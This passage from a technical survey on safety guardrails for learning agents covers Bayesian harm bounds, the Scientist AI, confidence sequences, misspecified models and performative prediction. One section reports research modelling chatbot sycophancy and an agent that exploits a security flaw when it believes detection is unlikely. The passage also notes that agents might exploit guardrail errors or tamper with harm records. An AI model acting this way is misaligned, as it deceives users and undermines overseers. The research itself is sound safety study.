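where $P(i^*)$ is the prior of the true theory. With a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula multiplies the largest product by 2,000. If one theory has nearly all the posterior weight and predicts a harm rate of 1%, the bound is about 2,000%. It can fall below 100% only if that theory predicts less than 0.05%.

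A stronger bound uses a *credible set* of theories. With theories ranked from highest to lowest posterior, the set contains each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the set contains every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, the highest harm rate that any theory in the set predicts for an action is a valid bound for that action. In the example, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. If every theory in the set predicts at most 1%, the bound is 1%.

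Nobody knows which theory is true, so its prior is unknown too. A designer has to make $\alpha$ small enough to cover every theory that might be true, and a longer list requires a smaller $\alpha$. With a million equally weighted theories, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00000005. If the data are informative, making $\alpha$ this small requires few extra observations. Suppose an action has a true harm rate of 10%, and a rival theory with the same prior as the true one predicts 50%. It typically takes about 21 uses of the action for the rival's posterior probability to fall below 0.0005, and about 46 for it to fall below 0.00000005.

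### Valid but loose

Now suppose the hospital's guardrail blocks any drug whose bound exceeds 5%. Both theories are in the credible set at the start, so the bound for the newer thinner is 50% and the guardrail blocks it for everyone over 80. Both theories give the same probabilities for these patients' outcomes on the older drug, so the weights stay at 99% and 1%. If the mild theory is true, the bound remains 25 times too high while the guardrail is in place. With $\alpha$ at 0.0004, five patients over 80 taking the newer thinner without a bleed would remove the severe theory from the set, but the guardrail prevents anyone in that group from getting it.

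The bound remains valid because Ville's inequality holds whatever data the agent collects. The bound tightens only with observations that are less likely under the cautious theories than under the true one, but the guardrail blocks the actions that would produce them. The two-worlds proof still applies, and the prior helps only by ruling out some possible worlds in advance.

Bengio and colleagues also call their lower bound on the true theory's posterior "tight". In their example, the first observation is certain to be a 1 under a false theory, but has probability $\delta$ of being a 1 under the true one. If it is a 1, the true theory's posterior falls and never recovers, because the two theories make identical predictions from then on. With a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the posterior falls to 0.000505, almost exactly the lower bound. No general proof could therefore raise that bound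 by much, but the example doesn't show how close the harm bound comes to the true harm rate.

A guardrail that allows some testing can still leave the agent with too little evidence. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses a machine that may be healthy or worn. A command of size $u$ earns $u$, but in a worn machine it also uses up $\theta u^2$ of a limited heat allowance $d$. After each command the controller receives a noisy reading, which averages $\theta u$ if the machine is worn and zero if it is healthy. To stay safe in case the machine is worn, the controller must keep the sum of all $u^2$ below $d/\theta$. However long the machine runs, this limits the expected evidence to $\theta d/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

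With $\theta=1$, $d=10$, $\sigma^2=1$, a maximum command of 1 and 1,000 rounds, the controller can typically collect evidence of about 148 to one that the machine is healthy. To keep the chance of overheating a worn machine below one in a million, it needs evidence of around a million to one before it exceeds the allowance. A healthy machine could earn a reward of 1,000, but a controller that always allows for a worn one earns 100. Saligrama also proves that a controller can recover nearly all of the lost reward if it has a safe, repeatable test that keeps producing information. Braking as hard as possible is such a test in one of the examples.

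### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried their bounds on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There were ten actions and at most 25 turns per episode. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, which the agent could see, and a hidden list determined which features counted towards the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all had the same prior. An action's average reward was the number of counted features it had, and random noise was added to each reward. The agent favoured actions with a high expected reward. But if a reward exceeded a set threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the actions with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous.

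The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with different limits on the harm rate. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every action.

| What the guardrail compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| The true harm rate | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| The average harm rate, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true rate |
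| The harm rate of the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the credible set with a low $\alpha$ |
| The highest harm rate in the credible set | With $\alpha$ near 0, few deaths and little reward, because it rejected almost everything; with $\alpha$ near 1, few rejections and frequent deaths |

Even the guardrail that used the true harm rates allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%, because the risk adds up. If every action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm in 25 turns is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. To keep the risk per episode at 10%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.4%. A designer who uses an estimated bound must also account for the chance that the bound is wrong. With $\delta=0.05$ and a limit of 0.4%, the total risk over 25 turns is at most 5% plus 25 times 0.4%, or 15%.

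For the bound to hold with 95% confidence in this experiment, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The credible-set guardrail performed about as well as the weighted-average guardrail when $\alpha$ was in the middle of the range from 0 to 1, far above both thresholds.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the credible-set bound was at least as high as the true harm rate. With a large $\alpha$, it was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm rate of 50%, it was usually too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, for which an overestimate matters less. In these runs the agent chose at random and the guardrail blocked nothing, so they don't measure how loose the bound becomes when a guardrail cuts off the data. The bandit is also a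 favourable case because its actions share features, so the agent can learn about a dangerous action by taking a safe one.

### Open problems and the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues leave six problems open. The bound may greatly overestimate harm, and they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. Calculating the posterior exactly is too hard for any realistic list of theories, and so is finding the most cautious plausible theory before every action. They expect neural networks to approximate both. A theory that explains everything the agent has seen would be too large to work with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations. Someone also has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Finally, the approximations will contain errors, and an agent might learn to exploit them. The proof has two further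 limits. If no theory on the list is true, the posterior may never settle, and if an agent tampers with the harm records, the data no longer favour the theory that describes actual harm.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the problem of approximation and describe the Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded. Its core is a neural network trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A guardrail uses these estimates to withhold any output that would make harm too much more likely than doing nothing would. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The system would predict the patch's benefits and harms and compare them with preset limits before deciding whether to allow it.

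The main theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one whose errors would let serious harm past the guardrail. The chance is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training error, before training favours some networks over others. The second is the factor by which training might increase that share. If one network in a million were dangerous and training made such networks at most 100 times as common, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They do not measure either number, but they argue that both should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates and the training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions.

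This guarantee is relative to the posterior, whereas the 2024 result bounds the true harm rate. In the hospital example, a perfect network would report the weighted average of 2.5%, and a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the newer thinner for patients over 80. If the severe theory is true, half of these patients will bleed. This would not count as a failure under the 2026 theorem, which excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data are sufficient.

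### Confidence sequences

Statisticians can get similar guarantees without deciding how plausible each harm rate is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with 95% probability at a sample size fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the difference is that "for all $t$" moves inside the probability statement:

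$$P(\theta\in C_t\ \text{for all}\ t)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace confidence sequences to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. They show that the definition of a confidence sequence is equivalent to requiring that its guarantee hold whenever someone stops collecting data, for whatever reason.

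An analyst can build such a sequence by betting against every possible harm rate $h$. Each bet starts with a stake of 1 and uses odds that would be fair if $h$ were the true rate. If $h$ is the true rate, the stake is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore rule out every $h$ whose stake has reached 20.

In the earlier example of 600 refills in Utah without a recorded harm, an analyst who always bets the entire stake on no harm multiplies it by $1/(1-h)$ with each harmless refill. After 600 refills, the stake has passed 20 for every $h$ above 0.5%. This is the same limit as for a sample size fixed beforehand, but the company may stop whenever it likes, as long as it committed to this way of betting at the start. However, the first harm reduces every stake to zero, so the limit can never improve after that. Spreading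 the initial stake evenly over all possible harm rates avoids this problem but raises the limit to 1.6%.

Howard and colleagues also give a formula that needs fewer assumptions. For outcomes that are no more variable than a standard normal distribution, in a precise sense, the interval is

$$\bar X_t\pm1.7\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/\delta)}{t}}.$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, the margin is half as wide. At 95% confidence, this gives an upper limit of 8.0% for the 600 refills, compared with 5.0% from Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed sample size. Howard and colleagues find that the best of their sequences stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval across sample sizes that span a factor of 100,000.

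The betting method is closely related to the Bayesian bound. If the analyst spreads the initial stake over the theories in proportion to their priors, the stake against a theory always equals its prior divided by its posterior. The stake reaches 20 when the posterior has fallen to 5% of the prior, which is Bengio and colleagues' floor. The hospital could therefore keep each theory until its posterior falls below 5% of its prior, without having to guess the true theory's prior.

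Confidence sequences suit adaptive data because they don't require independent observations. If the hospital counts only patients who took the newer thinner, the program's decision to drop the drug is a stopping rule. The recorded harm rate is still distorted on average, but the intervals remain valid. If the hospital counts all its patients together, the sequence covers the average harm rate of the treatments they received, which may be far from the rate of any one drug. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the same mathematics to limit false alarms from a program that continuously checks whether a learned safety rule still holds.

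The method fails if the stake is not a supermartingale. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) describes how this happens when observations share a hidden cause. Suppose all the hospital's patients receive the drug from one batch, and batches differ in quality. Good results in the first patients make good results in later ones more likely, so a bet against the average harm rate over all batches can grow in expectation even when that rate is correct. The paper's remedy is to take the hidden cause as given, which gives the hospital a valid limit for this batch but not for the drug in general.

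### What adaptive choice costs

Counting each action separately means that adaptive choice adds little to the width of valid intervals, but it wastes information. A hospital would rather use a regression to estimate how risk depends on dose, age and kidney function from all its patients together. With a regression, adaptive choice can make valid intervals much wider.

Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, shows this with a design built to mislead. In its simplest version, the outcome is $\theta_1 a+\theta_2$ plus noise, where $a$ is the dose and $\theta_1$ is the effect the analyst wants to know. In one world both coefficients are zero. In the other, $\theta_1$ is 1 and $\theta_2$ is unknown. The design estimates $\theta_2$ from the data so far as if $\theta_1$ were 1, then sets the next dose to minus that estimate. The predicted outcome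 is then zero in both worlds. If the dose adjusts continuously, the data never favor either world. The seller whose price sat where two demand curves crossed had the same problem, except that here the dose keeps changing.

Lattimore also simulated the design with separate observations, 100,000 in each of 1,000 runs. The true effect was zero, but the usual estimate clustered around 1. With doses fixed in advance, an estimate is typically off by about one standard error. With ten unknown coefficients instead of the single $\theta_2$ and the same amount of data, Lattimore's formula implies no estimator can have a typical error below about 4.6 standard errors.

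Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, had earlier proved what they believe was the first lower limit on the width of valid intervals under adaptive choice. One of their related limits, on the size of the error, does not apply when there is only one coefficient. This is consistent with the modest extra width needed to track a single action. The extra width needed with several coefficients is easy to underestimate. Lattimore found errors in two published proofs, one of them Lattimore's own, that had put it too low.

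Analysts use flexible curves when they don't know the shape of the relation between dose and risk. For these curves, the question remained open until Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) published *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*. The usual interval is an estimated standard deviation times a multiplier. When the doses are fixed in advance, a multiplier that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations $n$ is generally enough. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that when doses are chosen adaptively, the multiplier for one family of curves has to grow like $n^{1/(4s)}$, where $s$ measures how smooth the curves are. With $s=1$, going from 100 observations to a million makes the necessary multiplier ten times as large. Their result covers intervals centred on the usual estimate, and other kinds may do better. It is also unknown whether the most widely used families of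 curves have the same problem. This matters for safe exploration because algorithms such as SafeOpt use intervals of this kind to decide which actions to allow.

A bound that holds whatever the agent chooses has to cover these worst cases, even though a hospital program is unlikely to choose doses in order to confuse its analysts. An agent can avoid much of the extra width in its intervals by giving up some of its freedom. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that the best known algorithms for such problems work in batches or eliminate options in stages, which limits how far the choice of data can depend on the noise. The hospital could update its program every month instead of every night and use the narrower intervals within each month. But if a drug turned out to be dangerous, the program would keep recommending it until the end of the month.

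## Theory of agents that learn with a wrong model

The Bayesian bound on harm assumes that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one, but a list of hypotheses about patients and drugs is unlikely to include one that is exactly right. Statisticians call a list that leaves out the truth *misspecified*. An agent with such a list can still apply Bayes' rule to every observation and become very confident, but any hypothesis it becomes confident in will be wrong.

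### A fair coin and two wrong theories

Bengio and colleagues give a small example in an appendix. Someone keeps tossing a fair coin, and the agent considers only two theories, which it starts out thinking equally likely. Suppose that under one theory heads comes up 70% of the time, and under the other 30%. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% theory by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so

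$$\text{odds on the 70\% theory}=\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{\text{heads}-\text{tails}}.$$

The lead of heads over tails is a random walk, so it is certain to pass every number, positive or negative, again and again. The agent therefore swings forever between near-certainty of one theory and near-certainty of the other, and the swings become more extreme as the record grows. After 100 tosses the lead is typically about 10 either way, which gives odds of about 4,800 to one. After 10,000 tosses it is typically about 100, which gives odds of around $10^{37}$ to one in favour of a theory that is off by 20 percentage points.

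If heads stand for harm, the true harm rate is 50% and the hospital's two theories put it at 30% and 70%. With $\alpha$ at 0.0004, the credible set excludes the 70% theory whenever harmless outcomes outnumber harmful ones by ten or more. After 10,000 patients, there is a 46% chance that the hospital's upper bound is 30%. If either theory were true, the upper bound would be below the true rate less than 0.1% of the time.

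The fair coin is a special case because it is equally far from both theories. Usually one theory is closer, and beliefs settle on it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, presents the general result, which Berk proved in 1966. With independent observations, beliefs concentrate on the theories with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. For a true harm rate $h$ and a theory that predicts $g$, this is

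$$D=h\ln\frac{h}{g}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-g}.$$

In Liang's example, the true rate is 2/3, but the agent considers only 4/5 and 1/2. The divergence is 0.049 for 4/5 and 0.057 for 1/2, so the agent becomes certain of 4/5.

The closest theory does not always have the nearest percentage. If the true harm rate is 10% and the only theories are 1% and 25%, beliefs settle on 25%, because each harm that occurs counts heavily against the 1% theory. This gives some protection against badly underestimating a rare harm, provided the theories include a higher rate.

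### When actions choose the data

Berk's theorem assumes that the agent has no influence on its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to agents whose actions determine what they observe. Suppose a policy $\sigma$ takes action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$. The action leads to outcome $y$ with true probability $Q(y\mid x)$, while theory $\theta$ gives that outcome the probability $Q_\theta(y\mid x)$. The distance between the theory and the agent's own data is then

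$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

Each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it, so a theory incurs no penalty for being completely wrong about an action the agent never takes.

A policy is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if all its actions are optimal under a single belief that gives weight only to the theories with the smallest $K(\sigma,\theta)$. The actions determine the data, the data determine which theories fit best, and the same actions are optimal given those theories. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. Their proof adds small random variations to the payoffs, and it does not guarantee that behaviour settles.

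Economists already had a related concept, the *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent correctly predicts the results of the actions it takes but may be wrong about the results of actions it never takes. Incomplete learning, as with the abandoned drug, ends in such an equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo show that every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if the truth is on the agent's list. If the truth is missing, the agent can also be wrong about actions it takes every day.

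In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2, which brings average sales of 34, or 10, which brings average sales of 2. The seller knows that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The true line has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, but the seller considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the low price 35 times out of 36 and the high price once. The seller believes both prices earn about 67 on average, but the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The seller therefore keeps charging the high price occasionally and never learns how much less it earns.

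### A harmful pill that seems to work

Esponda and Pouzo also analyse an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Because performance varies by chance, a bad performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.

The same mistake can make a harmful treatment look good. Suppose patients report a wellbeing score every day, and the scores vary purely at random, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program may give anyone who scores below 0 today a pill, which lowers tomorrow's score by 0.3. If harm means a score below −1 tomorrow, the true harm rate is 16% without the pill and 24% with it.

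In every theory on the program's list, tomorrow's score equals today's score plus an effect of the action plus noise. The theories differ only in the effects of the pill and of waiting. All of them are wrong, because tomorrow's score does not depend on today's.

Suppose the program gives the pill to everyone eligible. These patients' scores average −0.8 today and −0.3 tomorrow, so under the closest theory the pill raises the score by 0.5. The scores of patients who get no pill average +0.8 today and 0 tomorrow, so under the same theory waiting lowers the score by 0.8. For a typical eligible patient, the program then estimates a harm rate of 24% with the pill and 73% without it. It therefore keeps prescribing the pill, and the policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

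Assigning the pill at random does not correct this program's error. If it gives the pill to a random half of the eligible patients, those who go without improve by 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for those who take it. The data now show that the pill is harmful. But the program estimates a single effect of waiting from all the patients who wait, and two-thirds of them started above average and got worse. It therefore estimates that waiting lowers the score by 0.27 and still rates the pill as better. This would happen whatever share of eligible patients took the pill. A statistician who ignored the model and compared the two random groups would correctly find that the pill is harmful.

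### Sycophancy as a wrong model

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses Berk–Nash reasoning to explain why chatbots misbehave. Its main case is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In the paper's model, a chatbot whose goal is user approval can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of correction with probability $p_H$. The chatbot's theories have only one parameter, $\theta$, and assume that agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$ and correction with probability $1-\theta$. The chatbot therefore cannot represent users who like both or neither.

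If the chatbot agrees in a share $\pi$ of its conversations, the closest theory is

$$\theta^*=\pi\,p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and the chatbot prefers to agree when $\theta^*$ is above 50%. This gives four main regions.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Can settle on either |
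| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching |

A chatbot that knew both rates would correct users whenever correction was the more popular choice, which is half of all possible combinations. The model guarantees correction in only a quarter of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing correction requires rewarding honesty more than sycophancy and also having sycophancy fail more often than it succeeds. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with fluency in place of agreement.

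Suppose agreement wins approval 60% of the time and correction 90% of the time. A chatbot that always agrees settles on $\theta^*=0.6$ and predicts that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time. Its prediction for agreement is exactly right, so its own data never reveal the error about corrections. A chatbot with a correct model could also get stuck agreeing if it never tried correcting anyone. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover this possibility, because their benchmark chatbot is given both rates from the start.

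The wrong model does make the error harder to fix. Suppose the chatbot corrects 10% of users as an experiment. With a separate estimate for each action, it would soon learn that corrections are popular. With the single parameter, $\theta^*$ falls only to 0.55 and the chatbot still prefers to agree. It has to correct more than 20% of users before it prefers correcting them.

Xu and colleagues also model deception. An agent can report a security flaw for a sure gain of 10, or exploit it, gaining 100 if undetected and losing 100 if detected. Reporting is better on average once the chance of detection exceeds 45%. If all the agent's theories put that chance at 10% or less, it will keep exploiting even if it is caught every time, because it has no theory that fits the record better.

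### Tests on language models

Xu and colleagues tested the sycophancy model on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each language model faced users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, and chose between "agree" and "correct". The researchers prompted it to maximise a satisfaction score and showed it the results of its last ten choices. They tried 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each, and analysed the last fifth of every run.

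The results resembled the table. The typical rate of sycophancy was close to zero in all six models when only corrections were popular, and the models agreed nearly all the time when only agreement was popular. Results varied widely from run to run when both were popular, and the models switched most often when neither was.

This supports the theory less strongly than it appears to, because an agent with no model of users would behave in much the same way if it repeated whatever had just worked and abandoned whatever had just failed. The single-parameter model makes a more distinctive prediction, that the chatbot's forecasts of approval for the two actions should add up to 100%, but the experiment did not test this because it measured only choices.

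In the deception experiment, the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that the risk was below 10% and that it should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". It chose the exploit almost every time, even when detection was certain. An agent told to assume a risk above 90% almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. These results show that language models can act out a fixed belief on request, but they are not evidence that training produces such beliefs.

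Neither experiment changed any model's weights, so it remains an assumption that the theorems apply to trained networks. The theorems describe a learner that updates by something like Bayes' rule over a known list of theories and then picks the best action. Training adjusts billions of weights in small steps, and nobody has shown that the resulting network must put honesty and agreement on a single scale. The formal result shows how sycophancy could persist in a learner that does put them on a single scale.

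Xu and colleagues propose building agents that cannot believe a dangerous action is safe, for example by preventing a risk-assessment module from reporting a probability below a fixed floor. When the true rate of harm is below the floor, the floor is a valid upper bound on that rate, but no amount of safe experience can tighten it.

### Whether more data helps

More data from the same policy will not correct any of these errors, and may make the agent surer of them, because Bayes' rule only compares the theories on the agent's list with one another. Liang illustrates this with an agent that considers two possible frequencies for a signal and then sees the signal every time. To apply the example to harm, suppose the agent's two theories are that 20% of patients come to harm and that 80% do, when in fact every patient does. The agent becomes certain of the 80% theory and still expects one patient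 in five to escape harm. Under that theory, the chance that the first 50 patients would all come to harm is only about one in 70,000.

The remedy is to test each theory directly against the data, which often takes few observations. In the coin example, an analyst can bet against each theory with a stake spread evenly over all possible rates, as for a confidence sequence. If 30 of the first 60 tosses are heads, both stakes have passed 20 and the analyst can reject both theories, a clear sign that the true theory was not among those considered.

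An overall average can hide the problem, so the checks have to be more detailed. The pill program predicts the average score of treated patients perfectly. But it predicts a harm rate of 8% for patients who started at −0.1 and 69% for those who started at −2, when the true rate is 24% for both. Grouping patients by starting score would reveal the model's error without any random trials.

Checking each action separately also helps. The chatbot that corrects 10% of users expects 45% of those it corrects to approve. If the model were right, nine or more approvals in ten corrections would occur less than 0.5% of the time. A few experiments can therefore show that the model is wrong long before there are enough to change what the chatbot does.

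No such check works if the agent never varies its actions. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent that can abandon its model for a rival that explains the data better. A wrong model can still survive against every possible rival, including the correct one, if the agent reaches a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the wrong model predicts the agent's data perfectly. The model of the chatbot that always agrees fits its data perfectly in this way. To find the fault, someone would have to make the chatbot correct a few users, or add records from another chatbot that does.

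## Theory of predictions that change outcomes

In the last three sections, an agent's choices determined which outcomes it saw, but the harm rate of each action stayed the same. A prediction can change the harm rate itself, as when clinicians are warned that a patient's blood pressure will fall and they prevent it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general mathematical framework for such cases.

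### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, each model has its own. If the hospital deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, the patients' records follow a distribution $D(\theta)$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a record $z$, and the *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that result from its own deployment:

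$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

"Risk" here means prediction error, not the chance of harm. The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data that test them. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that follow from its deployment:

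$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives back the same model.

Suppose 40% of a group of similar patients come to harm if nobody warns the staff, and that a predicted risk $f$ lowers the harm rate to $0.4-0.5f$. A model trained on records from before the warnings predicts 40%. With that warning, 20% of patients come to harm, so the retrained model predicts 20%. The staff now take less care, and the harm rate rises to 30%. The next model predicts 30%, and the rate falls to 25%. Each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and 26.7%, the value at which $f=0.4-0.5f$.

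At that point the prediction is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that harm occurs as often as the model predicts, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no error. But a doctor who takes 26.7% as the risk of leaving the patient alone underestimates that risk by 13 percentage points. Even unlimited data from the settled program would reveal only the harm rate when its warning is given, not the rate without a warning.

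The stable prediction isn't the optimal one either. Under squared error loss, the performative risk is $0.4-1.3f+2f^2$, which is smallest at a prediction of 32.5%. That prediction overstates the probability of harm, but it also makes harm rarer, and rarer outcomes are easier to predict. If the hospital only wanted to prevent harm, it would predict 80%, even though the actual rate of harm would then be zero.

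| Predicted risk | Actual harm rate | What is special about the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Equals the risk without a warning |
| 32.5% | 23.75% | Smallest squared error (performatively optimal) |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | Calibrated (performatively stable) |
| 80% | 0% | Least harm |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly to predictions and the loss function meets certain technical conditions. This is reassuring about prediction error, but the model that causes the least harm can still be far from both.

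### When retraining settles

Their main theorem has one condition on the world and two on the loss. The distribution $D(\theta)$ must not move by more than $\varepsilon$ when the parameters move by one unit, where distance between distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by shifting probability. The loss must curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola of curvature $\gamma$, and its slope must change at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data do. If

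$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the reaction has to be weaker than one for one. In the hospital it is half of that, since ten extra points of predicted risk remove five points of harm.

Now suppose the staff react more strongly and the harm rate is $0.4-1.2f$, or zero if that is negative. A warning of 40% prevents all harm, so the next model predicts 0%. Without a warning, 40% of patients come to harm, and the cycle starts again. A calibrated prediction still exists, at 18.2%, but retraining moves away from it. A model that starts at 20% goes to 16%, then 20.8%, then 15%, and the swings widen. Larger samples don't help, because this happens even with unlimited patients in every round. Perdomo and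 colleagues give counterexamples for all three conditions, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of them fails.

Training on older data can reduce these swings. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining on records from both earlier rounds and the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. If the hospital pools all rounds equally, including the one before it had a model, its successive predictions are 40%, 20%, 18.7% and 18.4%, approaching 18.2%. Deleting the older records as out of date would bring the swings back.

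### Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence events and still be calibrated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the retraining theorem as a counterpart of that result for learning algorithms.

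*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however strongly or abruptly people react to them. The result assumes that predictions can affect outcomes but not who the patients are, and that outcomes lie in a bounded range. The algorithm works through the patients one at a time, setting each prediction at a level where its past errors on similar patients and similar predictions cancel out. For each new patient, the final model picks at random one of the rules the algorithm used along the way. The model's calibration error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients used to build it, as in ordinary statistics.

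The randomness is sometimes unavoidable. In Perdomo's example, the chance of the outcome is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single prediction can be right. But a model that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% passes any calibration test that treats nearly equal predictions nearly alike.

This model explains none of the variation in outcomes. It always predicts about 50%, and the outcome occurs about half the time. Its mean squared error of 0.25 is the largest that any prediction could produce. A model that always predicted 0% would have an error of 0.01, because the outcome would then occur in only 1% of cases. If the outcome is harm, it occurs about 50 times as often under the calibrated model as under the 0% model, which fails a strict calibration test by one percentage point. The example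 is extreme, since predictions rarely determine outcomes so completely, but it shows that good calibration does not in general imply low harm.

### Accurate models that do harm

Predictions can also make themselves come true. Suppose 30% of patients come to harm with treatment and 80% without it, and doctors withhold treatment as futile when the predicted risk exceeds 50%. A model that predicts 30% is then perfectly calibrated, and so is one that predicts 80%. Retraining either model on the resulting data would produce the same prediction again.

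van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens in medicine. Their main example is a centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves the treatment for patients with a good outlook. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiation. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

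For example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy. The others have a 40% chance with it and 20% without. The model predicts 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. If the centre treats only patients with a predicted chance above 50%, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%.

Hospitals often judge such a model by its *discrimination*, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients predicted to do worse now do even worse. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC could rise for harmful models at ordinary treatment effects, even when the effect differed little between groups.

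The theorem assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In that setting, a change in AUC shows whether the model helped or harmed, but only to someone who knows whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
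|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
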